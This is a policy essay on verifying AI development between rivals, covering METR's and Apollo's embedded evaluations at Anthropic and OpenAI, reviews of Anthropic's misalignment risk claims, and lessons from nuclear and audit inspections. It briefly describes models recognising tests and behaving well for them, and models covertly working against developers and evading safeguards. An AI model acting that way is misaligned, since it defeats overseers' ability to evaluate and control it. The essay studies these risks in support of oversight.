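Huawei let British experts read its code because it wanted British customers. Rival laboratories and governments seldom have such leverage over each other, but they may be willing to open their systems to a third party. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot with METR, an American nonprofit that assesses advanced AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Companies guard this material from competitors, who could use it to train their own models.

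A third party can look at what rivals hide from each other and report only a conclusion. An instrument with a red and a green light does something similar for a warhead, but a person can also follow up a suspicious answer. A person can also be mistaken, partial or indiscreet, so the arrangement works only under certain conditions:

1. Access: the examiner sees enough to reach a conclusion, including things it did not know to ask for.
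2. Competence: it can tell when a reassuring result is wrong, for example because a model recognised a test and behaved well for it.
3. Independence: it does not need money, favours or future jobs from those it examines.
4. Protection of secrets: what it learns about one rival does not reach the other.
5. Freedom to report: it can publish an unwelcome conclusion, and say what it had to leave out.
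6. Acceptance: both sides believe that it meets the other five conditions.

A third-party examiner can be of little use to outsiders if it cannot share its findings or lacks the access to evaluate a system properly. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and asked people not to describe the work as an audit, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

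### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a much firmer legal basis. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure the material, and the agency's board can report a state that breaks its agreement to the UN Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws on what a state declares, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. It keeps the declarations confidential and compares all these sources with each other (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done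 so several times. The agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, which it knew about from American satellite photographs, and North Korea refused. In 1993, the agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council.

The safeguards exposed a false declaration but could not stop the programme. The agency's competence also depends partly on the states it inspects, because they can reject individual inspectors. In 2023, Iran barred several of the most experienced ones.

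Unlike North Korea or Iran, the United States and China are recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear-armed states, so they don't have to accept safeguards. Both have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but they choose which ones. An AI agency built on the same model would have the least authority over these two countries, which have the most advanced AI.

Krawec compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. She rates a confidential inventory of data-centre hardware as hard to achieve, because no international body could compel companies to submit one. A public database of news, patents and shipping records would be much easier, since nobody would have to consent to it. The agency refreshes its own database of this kind twice a day.

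### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

China has accepted American examiners in one sensitive field, company accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts.

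For more than a decade, China refused to let inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board examine audit firms there, citing its sovereignty and the risk that working papers contained state secrets. In 2020, after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted to inventing some $300 million of sales, Congress passed a law to press China to allow inspections. American exchanges would have to stop trading a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In 2021, the board formally found that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were blocking its inspections.

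American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. By the American account, the US audit oversight board could choose any firm and any audit without consulting Chinese officials, read complete working papers, and interview anyone involved. Inspectors could look at some items, such as personal data, but not copy them. China's securities regulator described the agreement differently, saying that the Americans would receive documents through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews.

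More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December 2022, the board announced it had obtained complete access for the first time. In reports the following May, it found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, meaning the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions. The board's chair called the results unacceptable but not unexpected for a first inspection.

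These poor marks are better evidence of real access than either government's description of the terms, because a staged inspection is unlikely to have produced them. In November 2023, the board also fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after finding that their staff had shared answers on internal training tests.

The inspections continued in the following years. Congress shortened the deadline for a trading ban from three years to two, and the board can reverse its finding of full access if China obstructs inspections. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to another regulator, but the Senate dropped the measure.

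The board is not neutral, since it is an American body that enforces American law. China accepted it because Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors on a known date. Beijing also had a way to protect its most sensitive files. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of staying, but leaving also put their later audits beyond the reach of American inspectors. A laboratory working for an army could not leave an AI agreement in the same way without defeating the agreement's purpose.

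### Examiners inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside examiners lasting, employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses dangers that arise earlier. A model can do harm inside a company long before customers see it, and the risk depends heavily on whether the company's own monitoring works.

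In October, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders examine some safety evidence and publish their reasoning because publishing the evidence itself would help criminals or competitors.

OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, gives four organisations separate tasks. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training.

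| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | An agreed task for each |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Selected models, records and staff |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Wider, covering confidential or non-public information |
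| Publication | No company veto, and METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Assessors write their own reports, with limits that vary |
| Funding | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce is unpaid, and METR's rule applies here too |

Сизов (2026) describes the terms at Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results. Transluce says this is not employee-like access, but it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

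Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way, but they can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The right was already useful by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to answer its main questions. Without this right, Apollo might have published an inconclusive report that readers mistook for a reassuring one.

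In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That seems fair, because helping a company fix its training, though valuable, is a different job from telling outsiders whether the company's claims are true.

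Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR has no such protection or power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people.

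METR's finances are a better sign of independence. Donations provide most of its funding, it refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, however. The social ties are harder to remove. People who understand the most advanced models tend to know the people who build them, so an examiner with no such ties might well be less competent.

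An examiner that holds several rivals' secrets is also a good target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy and codenames for unreleased models. Even so, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a foreign intelligence service would probably try harder.

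### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

On 20 October 2026, METR published its opinion of Anthropic's claim that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the claim by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. If one argument failed, the others might still hold.

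Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

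This makes the shared conclusion less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe because its training worked, its successor may be safe for the same reason, but if it is safe because it lacks some ability, the reassurance lasts only until a later model has that ability. A rival that read only "low risk" would not know which reason applied.

The private version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could not check much beyond this, because they worked only from the private report and not from the company's systems. They also wrote under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review, though it did neither.

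METR had much deeper access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risk had been low, but that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

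Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing. Rivals would want roughly this arrangement from a third party, but it leaves them with a conclusion they cannot check for themselves.

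### Laboratories that test each other

Rivals can also test each other's systems without a third party. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the model itself.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on many of the same tests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

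Each company published something favourable about a competitor, which makes the results more believable. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. But it also has a motive to exaggerate them, and tests that a company developed on its own models may not be fair to another's.

The access was also limited, since neither company saw the other's training data, internal models or monitoring. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow safety testing. A laboratory could hardly give a competitor the access METR has without revealing the methods it competes on.

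### Who could serve Washington and Beijing

The most obvious candidates are the government institutes that already test models, such as America's CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. They have skilled staff and experience of secret work, but they generally need a company's consent to test its models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). If an American company can refuse an ally's institute, Chinese examiners are unlikely to be given access.

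If each country instead had its own institute examine its laboratories and then exchanged the results, each country would be checking its own claims. Beijing has little reason to accept CAISI's findings on American models after the commerce secretary used the institute's results to announce that American AI dominates.

Another candidate is the joint secretariat in Daley's scheme. Brazil and Argentina, which had once pursued rival nuclear programmes, set up a similar body in 1991. Their joint agency sends competent inspectors from each country to check the other's sites. However, both countries had returned to civilian rule and were already giving up the contest when they created the agency. It helped them prove that the race was over, whereas Washington and Beijing would need theirs for a very different purpose.

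A neutral state could lend staff or a site. The 1953 Korean armistice relied on inspectors from four countries that had not fought in the war. One side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the other Poland and Czechoslovakia. The inspectors soon split into the same two camps as the sides that had chosen them. In 1956, the American-led command expelled the inspection teams from South Korea, complaining that the North was evading inspection.

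Singapore might be a better choice today, since it has a capable AI institute and good relations with both the United States and China. But American officials already worry that AI chips sent there end up in China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that a third party everyone trusts may be hard to find, and suggests neutral data centres that the rivals would build and guard together. A neutral country could host such a site, including a sealed facility for rerunning AI work, without having to judge the results.

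Joint technical work would require less trust than any of these. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could work together to detect underground nuclear tests. The group did not negotiate a ban or decide how much certainty would be enough. In 1984, countries from both Cold War blocs exchanged earthquake readings over the world's weather-reporting network. They exchanged full seismic recordings in 1991, and in 1995 they began a trial of a complete monitoring system.

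By the time governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, much of the technical work had already been done. The treaty's monitoring system has since registered all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It sends its data to the member states, which decide for themselves what the data show.

Daley considers the group an imperfect model because it took twenty years and could build on existing arms control institutions. He wants short rounds of testing that could start as separate national exercises. For example, American and Chinese engineers might each set up the same public model on ordinary chips, hide extra computation on the machines, and see whether the other side's meters could detect it. They could do this without exposing a real laboratory.

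AI training is also harder to observe from outside than an earthquake. Seismic waves reach instruments in many countries, while most evidence about AI training stays inside one building. A joint group could determine how well a meter works, but it could not supply the readings.

### Whether a third party only moves the problem

A sceptical government can object that using an examiner only replaces one party it cannot trust with another. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and that an honest examiner would detect cheating 90% of the time and never accuse an innocent state. A clean report from an examiner known to be honest would lower the chance of cheating to about 2%. If there is also a 30% chance that the rival secretly controls the examiner and would always have it report no cheating, the same clean report would lower the chance only to about 8%.

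That is still a useful improvement, and a mixed team could do better. If two such examiners both had to sign the report, and their faults were independent, the chance would fall to about 3%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two examiners led through the same tidied rooms will tend to miss the same things. Mixed teams also have a drawback. A government would feel safest appointing one of the examiners itself, but the host would then suspect that examiner of spying.

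Duplicating instruments reduces the need to trust whoever takes a measurement. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion at each other's test site, using their own equipment alongside the host's. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples from an investigation to at least two laboratories in different countries. It adds control samples whose contents it already knows, which may expose a careless or dishonest laboratory. Planting faults in some of the models sent to an AI examiner could provide a similar check on the examiner.

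The third reply is to publish the methods and as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but writes for herself, argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outsiders will have to trust examiners not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust the examiners' judgement on hard scientific questions. If examiners explain what they saw and how they analysed it, other scientists can tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also stresses repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

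This reply is most convincing where the evidence is not secret. A seismologist in Beijing can recalculate the size of an explosion from shared recordings, but no one there can check METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research in the same way, because the figures that would help them check it might also help them catch up.

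## How much verification is enough

Every way of checking a rival leaves some doubt, so verification is adequate when a party agrees to accept the doubt that remains. An engineer can estimate how often a monitoring system would miss a hidden training run, but governments have to decide what miss rate is acceptable.

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they could detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time to respond effectively, according to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification instead, which sounded stricter, but its negotiator Paul Nitze defined the term almost the same way earlier officials had defined "adequate", as quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*.

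Officials disagreed about which violations were significant. Some cared only about cheating that could change the military balance. Others thought every breach mattered, because a rival that got away with small ones would try larger ones. The most suspicious had a saying, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition, so no inspection could disprove it.

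One proposed ban on making bomb material would have counted as adequately verifiable even if monitors could miss secret production equal to 1% of the American stockpile each year. That amount was minor relative to the arsenals of the time, but it was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, thought a president who accepted that would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. When a senator compared adequate verification to a spouse being "adequately faithful", Brown replied that whether his wife would settle for that would "depend upon the alternative offered".

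### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Experts from both blocs had concluded in 1958 that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But underground explosions shake the ground much as earthquakes do, so seismologists could not always tell them apart, and inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites.

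Washington had originally wanted about 20 inspections a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces this figure to a plan to sample 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. Seismologists could estimate the number of tremors, but the 20% sampling rate was not a seismological requirement.

The table shows what inspectors could have achieved with each number of inspections if they had picked among 100 tremors at random and recognised any test site they visited.

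| Inspections a year | Chance of finding a single hidden test | Chance of finding at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

The real chances were probably higher, because inspectors would have started with the most suspicious tremors. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy singled out tremors in areas that seldom had earthquakes. Still, seven inspections would have fallen far short of guaranteeing that Washington caught a lone test, though even three would have been of some use against a long series.

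The United States kept lowering the number of annual inspections it asked for. Kennedy's officials thought eight to ten would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviets believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four in a conversation without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The United States lowered its request to seven in February 1963, and in April it reportedly joined Britain in proposing about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

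Better seismology justified some of this retreat, but it had hardly cut the need for inspections fivefold, and the rest was bargaining. In July, Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside, and left underground tests legal.

Meeting halfway at five inspections might not have saved the complete ban. The two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work, and Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

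### How opponents and supporters used the doubt

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher followed the test-ban debate from Eisenhower to Clinton in *The Politics of Verification*. One of the longest arguments in that debate was about whether a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off inside a huge underground cavity, which was possible at least in principle. As Daley summarises Gallagher's history, opponents of a ban assumed that a cheater would find suitable rock, dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the explosion, and they treated any remaining chance of successful cheating as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and what the cheater would suffer if caught. Both sides had real technical arguments, but neither side's standard of proof followed from them.

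In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher also criticises supporters who present arms control as a purely technical matter. This approach helps politically motivated opponents hide behind technical claims that nobody can disprove.

A dispute in 1987 shows how imprecise measurements can still make cheating risky. An earlier treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and seismic estimates of a test's size were accurate to within a factor of two 95% of the time. A Pentagon official told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. That made cheating sound easy, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, calculated in 1988 that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. For three such tests in a row, the chance was about 1 in 64,000. A cheater would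 also have to worry that a 300-kiloton test might measure 450.

The standard had also changed. In 1974, American officials had accepted a factor of two as adequate. When they later proposed an on-site method accurate to a factor of 1.3, they made 1.3 the new standard, and many people suspected they had chosen it to suit the method. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) likewise concludes that officials misused technical arguments to keep testing.

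Supporters of an agreement could misuse Gallagher's account to dismiss any awkward objection as politics. A fairer response is to ask the objector what evidence would be enough. For example, someone worried about training runs hidden across many small sites might name a size of run that monitors must be able to find. If an objector cannot name any acceptable result, they are probably objecting to the agreement itself.

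### When cheating does not pay

Monitors do not have to catch every violation to deter cheating. If *p* is the chance of detection, *L* what the cheater loses if caught and *G* what it gains by cheating, then cheating is unattractive when

*pL* > *G*.

This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even if caught.

| Situation | Gain | Expected penalty if caught | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
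| A modest advantage | 3 | 10 | Above 30% |
| A large advantage | 9 | 10 | Above 90% |
| A lasting lead | 100 | 10 | Even 100% is too low |
| A modest advantage, with a one-in-five chance that anyone imposes the penalty | 3 | 2 | Even 100% is too low |

Better sensors cannot solve the last two cases. If a government believes that the first country to build some powerful AI will stay ahead permanently, it may accept any penalty its rivals can impose afterwards. If it doubts that its rivals will impose a penalty, it has little reason to fear detection.

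The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defences, but the United States stayed in the treaty and later negotiated new ones. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) takes this as evidence that cheating need not end cooperation. That is right, but the same history could encourage a government planning to cheat.

Rivals can make penalties more believable by agreeing on them in advance and keeping them small enough to use. The 2015 Iran deal let other parties restore sanctions without abandoning the agreement. For AI, Daley suggests starting with extra inspections and moving on to suspending access to each other's markets. Extra inspections are the more credible threat, since closing a market also hurts the country that closes it.

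### Why most alarms may be false

A hypothetical system checks 100,000 computing jobs, of which 1 in 1,000 is a violation. It catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate jobs.

- Of the 100 violations, it flags 95.
- Of the 99,900 honest jobs, it flags 999.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, so a government that treated each alarm as proof would be wrong about 91% of the time.

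The share of alarms that are real depends on how common cheating is. If 1 job in 10 were a violation, about 91% of alarms would be real. Two governments can therefore see the same alarm and honestly disagree, because one already suspects cheating and the other knows it has done nothing wrong.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Repeating the test on the 1,094 flagged jobs would leave about 100, 90 of them real violations, but the system would miss 10% of violations instead of 5%. If the same quirk in a chip caused errors in both tests, the second would add almost nothing, so it should use different equipment from the first.

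The two governments could turn the step-by-step disclosures proposed in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* into a fixed procedure for each alarm:

1. Repeat the check on separate equipment.
2. If the mismatch remains, give the operator a short, fixed time to produce the relevant records inside the sealed facility.
3. If the records do not explain it, let inspectors examine the machine under managed access.
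4. Have a joint commission compare the case with earlier ones, and treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself.

A pattern of errors would often be more revealing than a single error. A meter that drifts at random should overstate computing about as often as it understates it, while a cheater's errors would nearly all understate it.

The two sides would also need to tolerate some apparent breaches. Under the 150-kiloton limit, a country that carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have had a 92% chance of at least one measuring 225 or more. Washington and Moscow agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for talks about them. A cheater could exploit such an allowance, so the limit has to be low enough that a small breach does not matter.

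### Detection in time

The American definition of adequacy requires detection early enough to respond. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips take about ten months to reach 10²⁶ calculations, and 100,000 chips take about one month. If monitors report monthly, and retesting, an inspection and a decision by ministers take another five weeks, up to nine weeks could pass before anyone acts. That is soon enough to interrupt the ten-month run, but the one-month run would already be over, although a site with 100,000 chips is harder to hide.

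A late discovery is still useful, because the victim can strengthen its defences or hurry its own work. But it cannot take the model back, since the cheater may have copied it. If monitors catch the run in time to stop it, the cheater loses the gain as well as paying the penalty, and the condition for deterrence becomes

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 10, early detection would deter the cheater if its probability were above 91%, whereas late detection could not deter the cheater even if it were certain. This is a strong argument for Daley's proposal that chips report on their work during a training run and that inspectors be able to challenge a suspicious run quickly.

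### Why a compute limit ages

A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would also lose its meaning as training methods improved. If developers needed half as much computing each year to get the same result, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations would achieve what once took 10²⁶. A developer could then stay just below the threshold and get a result that would originally have taken eight times as much computing.

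The two governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but 10,000 chips would then reach it in about five weeks, leaving monitors much less time. The rule would also cover more companies, so there would be more secrets to protect and more false alarms.

The Office of Technology Assessment proposed that governments begin with a 10-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which they could already monitor well, but build a network designed for 1 or 2 kilotons and lower the limit as they gained experience. An AI agreement could likewise start with equipment able to monitor much smaller runs than its first threshold covers.

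The harder problem is deciding how fast to lower the compute threshold. A joint team could retrain the same reference model every year and measure how much less computing it needed. But the team could use only methods it knew about, and the most important improvements might be trade secrets. Daley thinks a compute threshold is still worth monitoring in the near term, because a large training run leaves evidence before it ends, but he does not expect the threshold to work permanently.

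### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which creates doubt and then demands for more access. Domestic politics can make this worse, because opponents of an agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard of verification, which requires even more access.

The first link has good support, including Khrushchev's own explanation, but it can weaken. Egel and Vaynman point out that Soviet leaders came to see less need for secrecy in the mid-1980s, which made them more willing to accept intrusive inspections.

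Restricting information can create doubt, depending on what the state withholds. The sensor used under the 1987 missile treaty revealed very little, but that was enough to answer the inspectors' question.

The test-ban talks are mixed evidence that doubt leads to higher demands. Conservative senators insisted on an ironclad system, but the administration cut its request from about 20 inspections to about four while Moscow was still refusing to change its position. Officials also tightened the standard from a factor of two to 1.3 after finding a better instrument, even though the Soviet Union was becoming more open.

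A higher standard of verification is more likely to require extra access for AI than it was for nuclear tests, which governments could monitor more closely by improving seismometers outside the testing country. Daley's loop is therefore a serious risk for an AI agreement, though the nuclear record does not show that it is inevitable.

His remedies are meant to slow the loop. One is the monitoring design described earlier, which lets the inspected party check what leaves its site. He would also have testers measure what a rival could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not in a whole system under attack by a state.

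He would also have experts try to cheat the system under conditions both sides set beforehand. The experts would disclose their funding, and other teams would repeat the work. They would publish their conclusions and margins of error but keep the most useful evasion methods secret. Anyone demanding more access would then have to point to a tested weakness. A determined opponent could still reject the experts, but an undecided legislator could see whether an objection rested on a test or a hypothetical.

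### Whether partial verification is better than none

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, accepted that a test ban carried some risk but thought the United States would face a greater risk without it. That is the best argument for partial verification, because the alternative to an imperfect agreement is usually an unrestrained rival.

Partial verification can also produce useful information even when the other side cheats. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010, yet the flights gave it important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014. It could share that information without exposing its spies.

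The best argument against weak verification is that it creates a false sense of security. The George W. Bush administration proposed a ban on producing bomb material, with no international verification. According to New Paradigms Forum, defenders of this approach thought it more honest to set a norm and admit that nobody could verify compliance. Partial verification can also let inspectors learn enough to threaten the host but not enough to deter it from cheating.

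How much verification is enough depends mainly on what an honest party gives up. If the United States and China agreed to declare their training runs, each would give up some secrecy but could keep building. If monitors missed a Chinese run, the United States would not be much worse off than without the agreement, provided it had not relaxed its own monitoring, so partial verification is probably worth having. Under a cap on training, the honest party also holds back its own development, and one missed run could leave it far behind. It should accept a cap only if it could catch up after discovering the breach, or if monitors were very likely to stop the run in time.

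A government can protect itself against violations that its monitoring misses. In 1963, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the limited test ban on condition that the United States improve its monitoring and keep testing underground. The drawback was that underground testing became routine, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on developing new warheads for decades.
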